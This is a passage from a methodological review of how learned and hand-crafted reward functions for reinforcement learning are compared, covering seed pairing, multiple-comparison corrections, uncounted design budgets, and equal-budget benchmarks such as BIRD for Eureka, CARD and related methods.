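Pairing multiplies the required number of searches by the same factor, 1 − ρ. For the 15-point difference, the number per condition falls from 110 to about 56 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 23 at 0.8. Pairing doesn't improve precision at zero correlation, and it reduces precision if the correlation is negative.

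Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where a learning government set taxes with or without a basic income. Under one objective, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With 22 seeds per condition, pairing the runs gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

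Reward searches may benefit much less from pairing. Wang and colleagues' prompt-matched comparisons paired refinement and one-shot training on both seed and initial reward. The published standard deviations and intervals imply a correlation near zero for Haiku on KeyCorridor and a negative one for DeepSeek, though ten pairs allow only a rough estimate. This is probably because refinement rewrites the shared reward and changes the outcome most when that reward is bad. The comparison between refinement and the population search on KeyCorridor implies a correlation of about 0.3, which would reduce the number of searches needed from 110 to about 80. Researchers can estimate the correlation in a pilot with paired seeds before relying on it.

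Giving two runs the same seed doesn't guarantee that they start under the same conditions. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with neural networks of different sizes. If the whole program uses one random-number generator, setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the agents start in different places. The researchers recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment.

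### Six comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Across six independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version, which Wang and colleagues used, is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on.

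None of their six prompt-matched comparisons passed the test. The closest was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, with four improvements and six ties. The test gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if each nonzero difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Four differences have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of signs, and two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the result. The p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, which Holm's correction for the six comparisons raises to 0.75.

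With only four improvements, the result could not have been significant even without the correction, however large those improvements were. To pass the correction as the smallest of six p-values, it would have needed at least eight improvements and no losses. If four in ten searches improve, getting eight improvements takes about 20 searches.

The bootstrap interval for the same comparison, 3.7 to 29.4 points, excludes zero. A bootstrap interval comes from repeatedly resampling the observed differences with replacement and recording how much their average varies. Here no difference was negative, so no resampled average could be either, and only 0.6% of resamples would be all ties. The interval was therefore bound to exclude zero, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears.

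Large differences easily remain significant after correction. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, all seven designated MiniGrid comparisons did, including those where refinement had a large lead over longer training on the original reward.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of searches needed to detect smaller effects. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, detecting the 15-point difference takes about 170 searches per condition instead of 110. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends Bonferroni-corrected bootstrap intervals, or control of the false discovery rate for studies with many related hypotheses. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which allows more false alarms than Bonferroni but gives more power. Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons.

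### An unresolved difference is not equality

In the prompt-matched comparison for Haiku on KeyCorridor, the interval runs from −40.3 to 30.5 points, so refinement could be anything from very harmful to very helpful. For DeepSeek on DoorKey-8×8, the interval runs only from −0.8 to 1.3. Neither difference is significant, but only the DeepSeek result is evidence that the two conditions perform about equally well.

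To show that two conditions are equal, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a standard deviation of 40 points and a margin of 15, this takes about 120 unpaired searches per condition, even if the true difference is zero. Best-of-3 and refinement had equal averages on UnlockPickup, with an interval from −7.9 to 6.9 points, which rules out a 10-point difference but not a 5-point one.

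### Matched budgets and repetitions compete

Detecting the 15-point difference between two methods that use 4,500 episodes per search would take about 220 searches in total, or about a million episodes. Running ten searches per method uses 90,000. A robot-arm search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* usually takes 40 million steps and five hours, so 220 of them would take about 9 billion steps and 46 days on one eight-processor machine.

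Each additional control leaves less computing time for the others. Ten repetitions each of refinement and six controls, at 4,500 episodes per repetition, require 315,000 episodes. The same number of episodes would allow 35 repetitions each of refinement and a single control, which would reduce the difference detectable with 80% power from 50 points to 27.

Matching the budget also lengthens each control run. With 45,000 episodes, a researcher could train one-shot agents 15 times for 3,000 episodes each or ten times for the full 4,500. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is 10.3 points with 15 runs and 12.6 with ten. On KeyCorridor, matching was worth the loss of precision because the extra training added 23.6 points, which shorter runs would miss no matter how many there were. It wasn't worth it on DoorKey-8×8, but this was only clear after running the longer control.

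When the budget can't cover enough searches and seeds, Patterson and colleagues advise running a different experiment, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to study something else. In reward design, that could mean choosing a task that needs less compute, using a single control, or limiting the claim to two particular rewards, which requires no repeated searches.

### Choosing seeds and reporting intervals

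*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents with the same algorithm and settings and split them into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. Even 30 can be too few when an algorithm occasionally fails badly.

Newer measurements show that the number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Its measure of interval width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. These figures describe training seeds, so they can guide how many times to retrain on a reward, but not how many times to repeat a search.

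Patterson and colleagues recommend bootstrap confidence intervals by default, and intervals based on Student's t-distribution when the scores look roughly normal. They advise against using standard errors as error bars. With ten runs and normal scores, a band of one standard error on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only about two-thirds of the time. They also prefer an interval for the difference between two methods to a separate interval for each, since two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

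*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) follows much of this advice. It uses the same 50 training seeds for every variant and bootstraps the paired differences. For success rates, it uses Wilson intervals, which remain informative when every run succeeds. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. If ten out of ten searches succeed, the interval is 72% to 100%, so the method could still fail one time in four.

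Someone who plans to run a search only once needs to know how much results vary between runs, as well as the average. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval for this, a range that contains a chosen share of all runs, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence. As runs are added, a confidence interval for the average shrinks toward zero width, while a tolerance interval approaches the method's actual spread. With only ten searches, a plot of all ten scores is more useful than either interval, especially when some searches succeed completely and others fail.

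Failed searches belong in the results too. Some of Wang and colleagues' best-of-3 searches never produced a valid reward, leaving only four of ten results on Hopper and five of ten on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An average over the completed searches shows only how the method performs when it produces a valid reward. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping or rerunning failed runs, and suggest assigning them a very poor score if the failure reflects bad performance. In reward design, a researcher could also use the task's original reward whenever a search fails and count the resulting score as the method's.

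## Learned against hand-crafted rewards when both budgets count

A program that searches for rewards can log every trial run it starts, but a hand-crafted reward is usually published without such a log. Readers can't tell from the formula whether its designer trained agents on two versions or two hundred. A comparison that counts the program's trial runs but not the designer's therefore favors the hand-crafted reward. If it counts neither, it favors whichever side did more tuning, and readers can't tell which side that was.

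### How people arrive at a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% reported using trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found the same habit among research teams. It reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked authors for details. Eight teams explained how they had designed their reward. All eight had started with a weighted sum of terms and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with how the agent drove.

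Even the finished rewards were hard to reconstruct. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 students and researchers with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could for a version of the hungry and thirsty animal task described earlier. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, so even a one-hour session on a small grid had a design budget of about four training runs. Although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task score, 97% of participants added bonuses or penalties to it.

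Many participants ended up with a reward that suited only the algorithm or settings they were using. The researchers retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one algorithm, by 20,000 or more steps without hunger out of a million. Some of these cases may be luck, because each discarded reward was tested with three algorithms and had to do better with only one. But one participant gave up a reward that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger with the DDQN algorithm for one that averaged 1,031.

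A hand-crafted baseline therefore has an advantage when the comparison uses the same algorithm its author used, and may be at a disadvantage with a different one. Knox and colleagues suspect that training length matters too, since designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they use to test candidate rewards.

The number of reward versions a person tries can exceed the number of training runs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft between two flags. Participants trained no agents. After each change, they saw the total reward their weights gave to recorded flights, and which flights an expert preferred. The five participants who had only this information changed the weights 50 times on average, while the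 six who also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert averaged 44 changes.

Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts in the first group and 63% in the second. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce. Fifty revisions without new interaction can therefore fail to produce a useful reward. The design budget wasn't strictly zero, because the recorded flights came from agents that the researchers had trained on other rewards.

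### Eureka against the published rewards

Ma and colleagues make the best-known claim that learned rewards beat human ones. They report that Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Nine of the tasks come with the Isaac Gym simulator, and the other 20 are from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. The expert rewards are those the benchmarks' designers published with the tasks.

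The 83% appears to include ties. In their detailed results, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The 52% depends on how the researchers put different tasks on one scale. They computed

(learned − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training on the task score alone. A learned reward that equals the human one scores 1, so an average improvement of 52% corresponds to 1.52. The denominator can be very small. If agents reach 10% success with the task score, 12% with the human reward and 16% with the learned one, the normalized score is 3, for a gain of four percentage points. Ma and colleagues limited each task to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. The upper limit keeps a few extreme tasks from dominating the average, while the lower one hides how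 far any learned reward fell below the sparse one.

The comparison favors Eureka in several ways. It doesn't count the training runs used to search for a reward, which total 80 for one search and 400 for the main results, where the experimenters kept only the best of five searches. The search also selects rewards by the same task score used in the comparison, while the human designers may have wanted things that the score doesn't measure. For the humanoid robot, the score is forward speed. In a separate experiment, a person guided the search with written comments about the robot's gait. The resulting robot ran somewhat more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one from the ordinary search.

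Other features of the comparison favor the human rewards. It also leaves out their designers' trial runs, however many there were. More importantly, all agents trained with PPO settings that had been tuned for the human rewards. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why learning was less smooth with Eureka's rewards. The handicap is smaller than it looks, because Eureka's search tested every candidate reward under those same settings and kept the ones that did well.

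Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so their net direction is unknown. The experiment shows that a search of 80 to 400 training runs can find rewards that beat published ones, even under settings tuned for the published ones, but not that a person with the same number of extra runs would have done worse.

On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human reward. The resulting reward beat both the original human reward and the ordinary Eureka reward on every task they tried. The published human rewards evidently had room for improvement, which suggests that extra runs would have improved them. Part of Eureka's lead may therefore come from additional searching and not from having a language model write the reward.

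### The hand-crafted rewards on the grid worlds

Wang and colleagues included a hand-crafted reward in their main comparison, but its tuning was not recorded. The table gives success rates for some of the MiniGrid tasks, including LavaGap (a room with lava) and FourRooms (plain navigation).

| Task | Original reward | Hand-crafted reward | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
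| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 18.9% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Episodes counted | 3,000 | 3,000 plus unrecorded tuning | up to 4,500 |

Refinement had the higher average on seven of the 13 tasks and the hand-crafted reward on the other six, mostly by small margins. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim that rewards from language models are better in general, and none of their 12 designated statistical tests compares refinement with the hand-crafted reward.

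On DoorKey-8×8, a longer run could not have improved the hand-crafted result, so the only uncertainty is how many episodes the tuning took. If it took no more than 1,500, the hand-crafted reward scored at least as well with the same total budget or less. If tuning involved trying 20 versions for 500 episodes each, it took 10,000 episodes, and refinement used far fewer episodes in total but scored 2.4 points lower.

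KeyCorridor has the largest gap, 57.5 points, which is too large for training seeds to explain. But the hand-crafted reward didn't get the extended run that the original and one-shot rewards got. If an extended run added 23.6 points, as it did for the one-shot rewards, the hand-crafted reward would reach about 53%. That is still well below 86.7%, but close to the roughly 50% that refinement averaged in later reruns.

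The hand-crafted reward might also improve with equal tuning, as the one-shot rewards did when the experimenters selected the best of three. A person could write three versions of the reward, or try three sets of bonus sizes, and select among them with the same probes. Until someone tests this, the KeyCorridor result shows only that refinement beat one particular hand-crafted reward, not that it beats what people can write with the same budget.

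The FourRooms row suggests that the tuning wasn't exhaustive. Agents did better there without bonuses, so anyone who had tried a bonus size of zero and trained enough agents would have kept the original reward.

### One untuned coefficient

The same study also shows how much tuning can change a baseline's performance. Random network distillation (RND) is a general-purpose method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts poorly on observations the agent has rarely encountered, so its prediction error can serve as an exploration bonus. A coefficient, c, scales the bonus.

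In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used c = 0.1 on every task without tuning. They later tried three values on the two DoorKey tasks, with ten seeds each:

| Coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With the untuned bonus coefficient, RND appeared to ruin learning on DoorKey-5×5, a task that agents solve 99.8% of the time without any bonus. Dividing the coefficient by ten raised success by 85 points, more than the largest gap between refinement and the hand-crafted rewards. The tuned bonus no longer hurt learning, but it didn't improve on the original reward, which left almost nothing to gain.

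On DoorKey-8×8, none of the three coefficient values helped, so the ranking doesn't depend on which one is used. The other tasks had no such sweep, so RND's 10.4% on KeyCorridor could reflect either the method's real performance or another badly chosen coefficient.

Testing three coefficients in probes of 500 episodes would have used exactly the budget of a full reward search, so when one method tries three rewards, the other can try three coefficients.

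### What to hold equal

A fair comparison between a search and a person can match at least three different things, and each match answers a different question.

| Held equal | What the comparison shows | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total environment steps | Which approach gives the better policy for the same interaction | Human time, computing cost of the language model |
| Number of tuning trials | Whether the search proposes better candidates | Length of the trials, human time |
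| Human hours | Which approach makes better use of people's time | Interaction and computing cost |

To match total steps, a researcher can have people write rewards in a simulator that logs every training run and stops each person at the search's total. They may divide the steps into many short trials or a few long ones, as the search's designers could. Each person counts as one repetition, as does each complete search.

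Matching the number of trials is easier because it needs a person only at the start. Someone writes the terms of the reward and a plausible range for each weight, and a program then tries as many sets of weights as the reward-learning search tries rewards. Both methods should use the same trial length, number of seeds and selection rule. If the learned reward still performs better, a larger number of trials can't explain the difference.

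Human hours matter most to teams that have fast simulators and few engineers. Automated methods also take human hours, because someone has to describe the task, define a task score and give the generated code access to the right information. When Ma and colleagues tested L2R, an earlier language-model method, they had to hand-write a template and a set of reward components, partly copied from the human rewards.

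People can also save training runs by judging rewards in other ways. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal. When participants saw how well each reward agreed with a person's preferences, they picked rewards that led to good policies 41% more often. A comparison in human hours should allow such tools if it counts the time spent supplying the preferences.

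Nobody can recover the missing log for an existing reward, but a researcher can calculate how large the hidden budget would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a search took 40 million steps and agents then reach the target half a million steps sooner than with the hand-crafted reward. The search uses fewer steps in total only if the person used more than 39.5 million steps to design the hand-crafted reward, or about 40 full runs of a million steps. At one run per reward, that is roughly ten times as many rewards as participants tried in the one-hour study. Readers who know how the reward was designed can judge whether that is likely.

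### Tuning the reward and the training settings together

Matching the trials spent on rewards is not enough if one side also has better training settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured how much tuning the reward and tuning the training settings each contribute. They started from each task's default reward and let a program adjust its weights, the learning algorithm's settings, or both. The program tried many combinations in short runs and promoted the most promising to runs three and then nine times as long. Every search had the same total budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

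The researchers ran each search five times and trained ten new agents on each result. The table shows median task scores. In Humanoid and Ant, a walking robot must travel as far as possible, and in Wipe, a robot arm cleans a table.

| Task | Defaults | Reward weights tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
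| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On Humanoid with SAC, tuning the weights of the existing reward raised the score by 61%, without new terms or a language model. The tuning used 80 runs, the same budget as one Eureka search. The 61% isn't directly comparable with Eureka's 52% because the simulators and scores differ, but it shows how much this kind of tuning can improve a default reward. Published baselines rarely get it.

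On Ant, tuning the reward didn't improve PPO's performance, while tuning PPO's settings improved it by 20%. Researchers who tuned only the reward and kept the default settings would have concluded that little improvement was possible on this task.

Reward tuning and the tuning of training settings also depend on each other. On Lunar Lander, Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO agents with 100 values of a reward weight combined with 100 values of a training setting, with ten seeds per combination. The best weight for the distance to the landing pad varied strongly with the settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. A reward chosen under one group of settings may therefore work poorly under another.

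The safest way to compare a learned reward with a hand-crafted one is to give each its own search over settings, with the same number of runs. This need not double the budget. With SAC, joint searches over settings and reward weights usually needed only about a third of their budget to match the best search over either one alone, although they had more to adjust. Even a crude joint search, which tuned the settings but picked reward weights at random, did well, with Humanoid agents reaching 5,913 with SAC.

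Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. On that view, a shaped reward should be treated like a learning rate, which researchers already expect to be tuned for baselines.

### When many agents use the same reward

The strongest reason to leave out the design budget is reuse. A search happens once, but its reward can train any number of agents. Let D be the design budget of the learned reward, and let T_h and T_l be the interaction that one agent needs to reach the target score with the hand-crafted and the learned reward. For n agents, the learned reward takes D + n·T_l in total and the hand-crafted one takes n·T_h. The two are equal at

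n = D / (T_h − T_l).

Suppose a search uses 1,500 episodes and shortens training from 2,000 episodes to 1,400. Then n = 1,500/600 = 2.5, so the search saves episodes overall from the third agent onward. For a search of 40 million steps that shortens training from one million steps to half a million, n is 80. If the person's trial runs are known, D becomes the difference between the two design budgets. If agents never reach the target with the hand-crafted reward, the learned reward justifies the search from the first agent, unless another approach also reaches the target.

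Only agents that somebody needs count toward n, so the extra training seeds in a paper don't.

A comparison that leaves out the design budget of a published learned reward because others can reuse it also has to leave out the design budget of a benchmark's hand-crafted reward. Thousands of people may download the reward that comes with a popular benchmark, so each user's share of its design budget is close to zero.

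### Whether a reward carries over

Reusing a reward saves interaction only if it still works in the new setting. Booth and colleagues ran the largest test of this, with 5,196 reward functions for the hungry and thirsty animal. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

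The rankings were almost unrelated, with Kendall's τ between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). At 0.12, if there are no ties, two rewards come in the same order under both settings 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reward gave −1 whenever the animal was hungry or thirsty. Over 1,000 agents per setting, it led to about 12,600 steps without hunger out of 400,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 at 0.8.

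Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards that participants in the human study had written, the rankings under PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, had a τ of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13.

These correlations probably understate how well rewards carry over. Each rank is based on ten agents, and noise in the scores makes any two rankings look less alike. The extreme differences also shrank on retesting. One reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and only 107 with A2C, but in 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. All the evidence comes from one small grid. Still, a designer who wants to reuse a reward with another algorithm can't assume it will remain a good choice.

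The break-even number is sensitive to such failures. Suppose that a learned reward works in a new setting with probability p, and that when it fails, the user has spent T_l finding out and then trains with the hand-crafted reward. The expected interaction per use is T_l + (1 − p)·T_h, which changes the break-even number to

n = D / (p·T_h − T_l).

In the example with 1,500 search episodes, an 80% chance of success raises n from 2.5 to 7.5. At 70% or below, the search never saves as many episodes as it uses. The formula assumes that the hand-crafted reward always works, which may overstate its reliability.

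Small changes to the task can also make hand-crafted rewards fail. In the study with 30 participants, 25 submitted a reward whose best policy was correct when food and water were in neighboring corners of the grid, but only 14 of the 30 rewards led to a correct best policy when they were in opposite corners. Under some of the rewards that failed, the best policy was to stay at the water and collect a bonus for not being thirsty.

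Eureka is one example of successful reuse. Ma and colleagues searched for a reward that taught a robot hand to turn a pen to random orientations, then used the same reward to train the hand to spin the pen through a fixed sequence of orientations. This worked for several spinning patterns, but only when training continued from the policy learned on the first task. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward never completed a spin. Because the reduction in later training depended on keeping the policy as well as the reward, a break-even calculation for such a case has to add the first policy's training to D.

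## Automated reward-design methods compared at equal budgets

Papers that introduce an automated reward-design method usually report that it beats earlier ones. These papers use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, so their results are hard to combine. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tests six published methods in a single program, BIRD, and gives all but one the same number of training runs.

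### One program and one allowance

BIRD represents each method as a list of settings for the same design loop. The settings determine the language model's input, how many candidate rewards it writes, how the program scores the trained policies, and which reward the model revises next. Methods that share a setting run the same code, which rules out differences that arise only because two teams programmed the same step differently. For example, Eureka ranks candidates by a numerical score, while RDA, the method of Lee and colleagues, ranks them by a model's rating of video frames. Both then keep the top candidate, so BIRD uses one ranking routine for both.

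The other four methods are REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and CARD. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands, and creates new rewards by altering an existing reward or combining two. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all trained rewards in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to decide which branch to extend. R* extends Eureka by automatically recombining reward components.

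| Suite | Tasks | Steps per training run | Searches per method and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 (robot arm) | 10 | 1 million | 10 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 5 | 1 million | 10 |
| Assistax (robot that cares for a person) | 4 | 20 million | 5 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 2 | 1 million | 5 |

Each search has five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 training runs. That is 40 million steps on most suites and 800 million on Assistax. CARD uses far fewer and runs only on the first two suites. Claude Opus 5 writes all the rewards, and every method on a suite uses the same learning algorithm and settings. The researchers chose PPO with default settings for the robot arm because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any sensible reward. A team with a stronger learner might therefore find smaller differences between methods.

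Methods given the same number of environment steps can still receive different information. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* rank candidates by task success on Meta-World and by return under the environment's own dense reward on the other 11 tasks. The language model never sees that reward's code, but a person designed it, and nobody counted the interaction needed to do so. RDA doesn't use the dense reward.

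### Small differences between methods

REvolve was the strongest published method overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by enough that their confidence intervals didn't overlap. The intervals come from repeating each method's search, not from retraining on one reward, so they include the variation between the rewards a method finds.

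RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. A video usually shows whether a robot has pressed a button, but not how hard it is pressing on a patient's arm.

Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the weights. The searches also did not gradually converge on the environment's own human-written reward. In separate runs, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from that one, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the human-written one did not lead to better scores.

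The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, with five searches per combination on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation
- summarizing the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- picking the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward

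If none of the 30 had any effect, about 0.75 of the 95% intervals would still be expected to lie entirely above zero by chance. Four did, which is more than expected, though one of them could easily be a false positive. For the other 26, nine tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The test does show that an idea that helped in one paper often fails to help noticeably in another method or on other tasks.

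### CARD on a tenth of the steps

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which is designed to save both model calls and training runs. The language model writes one reward function per round. From the second round on, CARD checks whether the new function gives recorded successes a higher average reward per step than recorded failures. It compares averages because a failed episode often lasts longer and could collect a higher total. If the function gets too many of these comparisons wrong, CARD skips the training run and asks for a revision.

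Sun and colleagues compared the methods by the number of tokens they used. CARD used about 14,000 per search and Eureka about 663,000, or 47 times as many. Their version of CARD also uses much less environment interaction, because it trains on at most three rewards, while a published Eureka search trains on up to 80.

In BIRD, CARD runs for five rounds and trains in the first four, using 4 million steps in total. It scored worse than the other methods, but by less than the researchers expected given the tenfold difference in steps. They take this as a sign that trying more candidates per round has diminishing returns.

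The benchmark's plot against cumulative steps has one point per round, so most methods have points at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 million steps. CARD finishes by 4 million, before any other method has its first point. The plot therefore shows how much the larger budget improves results, but not which method is best with 4 million steps. The researchers could compare the methods at 4 million steps by stopping the other searches after four candidates. They could also compare them at 40 million by taking the best of ten CARD runs. The ten CARD searches they already ran on each task would provide one such result per task.

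CARD's score may also understate what the method can do. Its check needs a record of success, which only Meta-World supplies, so on MuJoCo every reward passes. CARD then returns its latest reward without ranking it against earlier ones. Sun and colleagues used two refinements, and when they added a third, performance fell considerably on two of nine tasks. The extra rounds in BIRD could have lowered CARD's performance in the same way.

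### What the common budget changed

Only CARD kept roughly its published number of training runs.

| Method | Published training runs | In BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 16 × 7 = 112 | 40 |
| RF-Agent | 8 × 11 = 88 | 40 |
| Eureka | 16 × 5 = 80 | 40 |
| R* | 16 × 5 = 80 | 40 |
| RDA | 4 × 5 = 20 | 40 |
| CARD | up to 3 | 4 |

RDA seems to gain from the change, but counting runs ignores how long each one is. Lee and colleagues trained each candidate for 50 million steps on their robot-arm tasks, so their searches used a billion steps, while BIRD's use 40 million. On HumanoidBench, Lee and colleagues already used eight candidates and five rounds, and BIRD cut each training run from 10 million steps to 1 million.

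REvolve had the largest share of its runs cut and still did best, so the cuts alone don't explain the ranking. The researchers did have to reduce its islands from 13 in the published version to three, because with eight candidates per round, most of the 13 would have held a single reward.

RF-Agent may have lost more from BIRD's smaller budget. With 80 candidates per method, Gao and colleagues found that it beat or tied Eureka and REvolve on all seven Isaac Gym tasks, with each of two language models. With 512 candidates, it also led on most of their harder two-handed tasks. RF-Agent uses a tree search, which needs results from several branches to identify those worth extending, and BIRD's five rounds leave little time for that. But BIRD also changed the tasks, the learner and the language model, so the smaller budget is only one possible reason why RF-Agent no longer stands out.

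In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a smaller budget lowers their method's task scores. The method gives the language model three roles: inventing new kinds of reward, stabilizing the best one, and combining good ones. The table shows R2E's task scores with five rounds and different numbers of candidates per round. Ant is a walking robot scored by speed, and AllegroHand and Pen are robot-hand tasks.

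| Candidates in total | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 120 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

In the main comparison, with 80 candidates each, R2E scored 7.3 on Ant and Eureka scored 6.6. Halving only R2E's budget would have removed that lead. If both budgets were halved, the ranking would depend on how much each method lost, which only a curve of score against budget for every method could show. BIRD's results rank the methods at 40 candidates, and the order could be different at 20 or 100.

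How a budget is divided also matters. R2E did better on all three tasks with 40 training runs split into five rounds of eight than with 48 split into three rounds of 16.

Researchers who introduce a method also choose the common budget for comparing it with others. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka 20 training runs on their robot-arm tasks, a quarter of its published number. Chang and colleagues used 80 runs per method, and Gao and colleagues used 80 or 512. In each paper, the new method came first on the measure the researchers emphasized. An equal budget prevents a method from winning by training more, but its size can still favor one method over another.

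### The budget for developing a method

BIRD also introduces two methods, which took the top two places. ERA-U makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and the program picks checkpoints by the candidate's own reward. The model that judges the videos gives two ratings on a continuous scale and also receives numerical data about the robot's state. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the environment's reward, or by task success on Meta-World, instead of by the judging model's rating.

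The overall ranking compares every search by one method with every search by another on the same task, and converts the wins into a chess-style rating. ERA-S rated clearly above REvolve, and ERA-U clearly above RDA. Some methods fell short of the maximum on 20 tasks. ERA-S had the highest average on nine of these, ERA-U had the highest on three, and the two tied on one. Published methods led on the other seven.

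An ERA search uses 40 training runs, the same as most of the other methods in the comparison. But the benchmark's table of compute use omits the 24 configurations tried while developing ERA-U, which took about 7.1 billion steps on four robot-arm tasks. That is about a quarter of the 28 billion or so steps used by all the Meta-World searches the table includes, which cover eight methods on ten tasks. Spread over the benchmark's 21 tasks, the development steps come to 340 million per task, more than eight ordinary searches would use.

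The table also excludes the test of 30 design choices that motivated the recipe. Five searches on each of nine tasks meant at least 45 searches per choice and at least 1,350 in total, close to the roughly 1,500 in the main comparison.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used to develop the older methods, which is unknown. But the researchers developed ERA-U on this benchmark, with its learners, language model and search budget, and did not give REvolve 24 attempts at better settings. The comparison therefore shows only that ERA-S beat REvolve as adapted from its paper. REvolve might do better if tuned with another 7 billion steps.

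The development of ERA-U also used information that the finished method does not use. ERA-U has no access to the task score during a search, but the researchers used task scores to choose between configurations. Most of the configurations also used demonstrations by a scripted expert to screen rewards. The researchers removed this screen because it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

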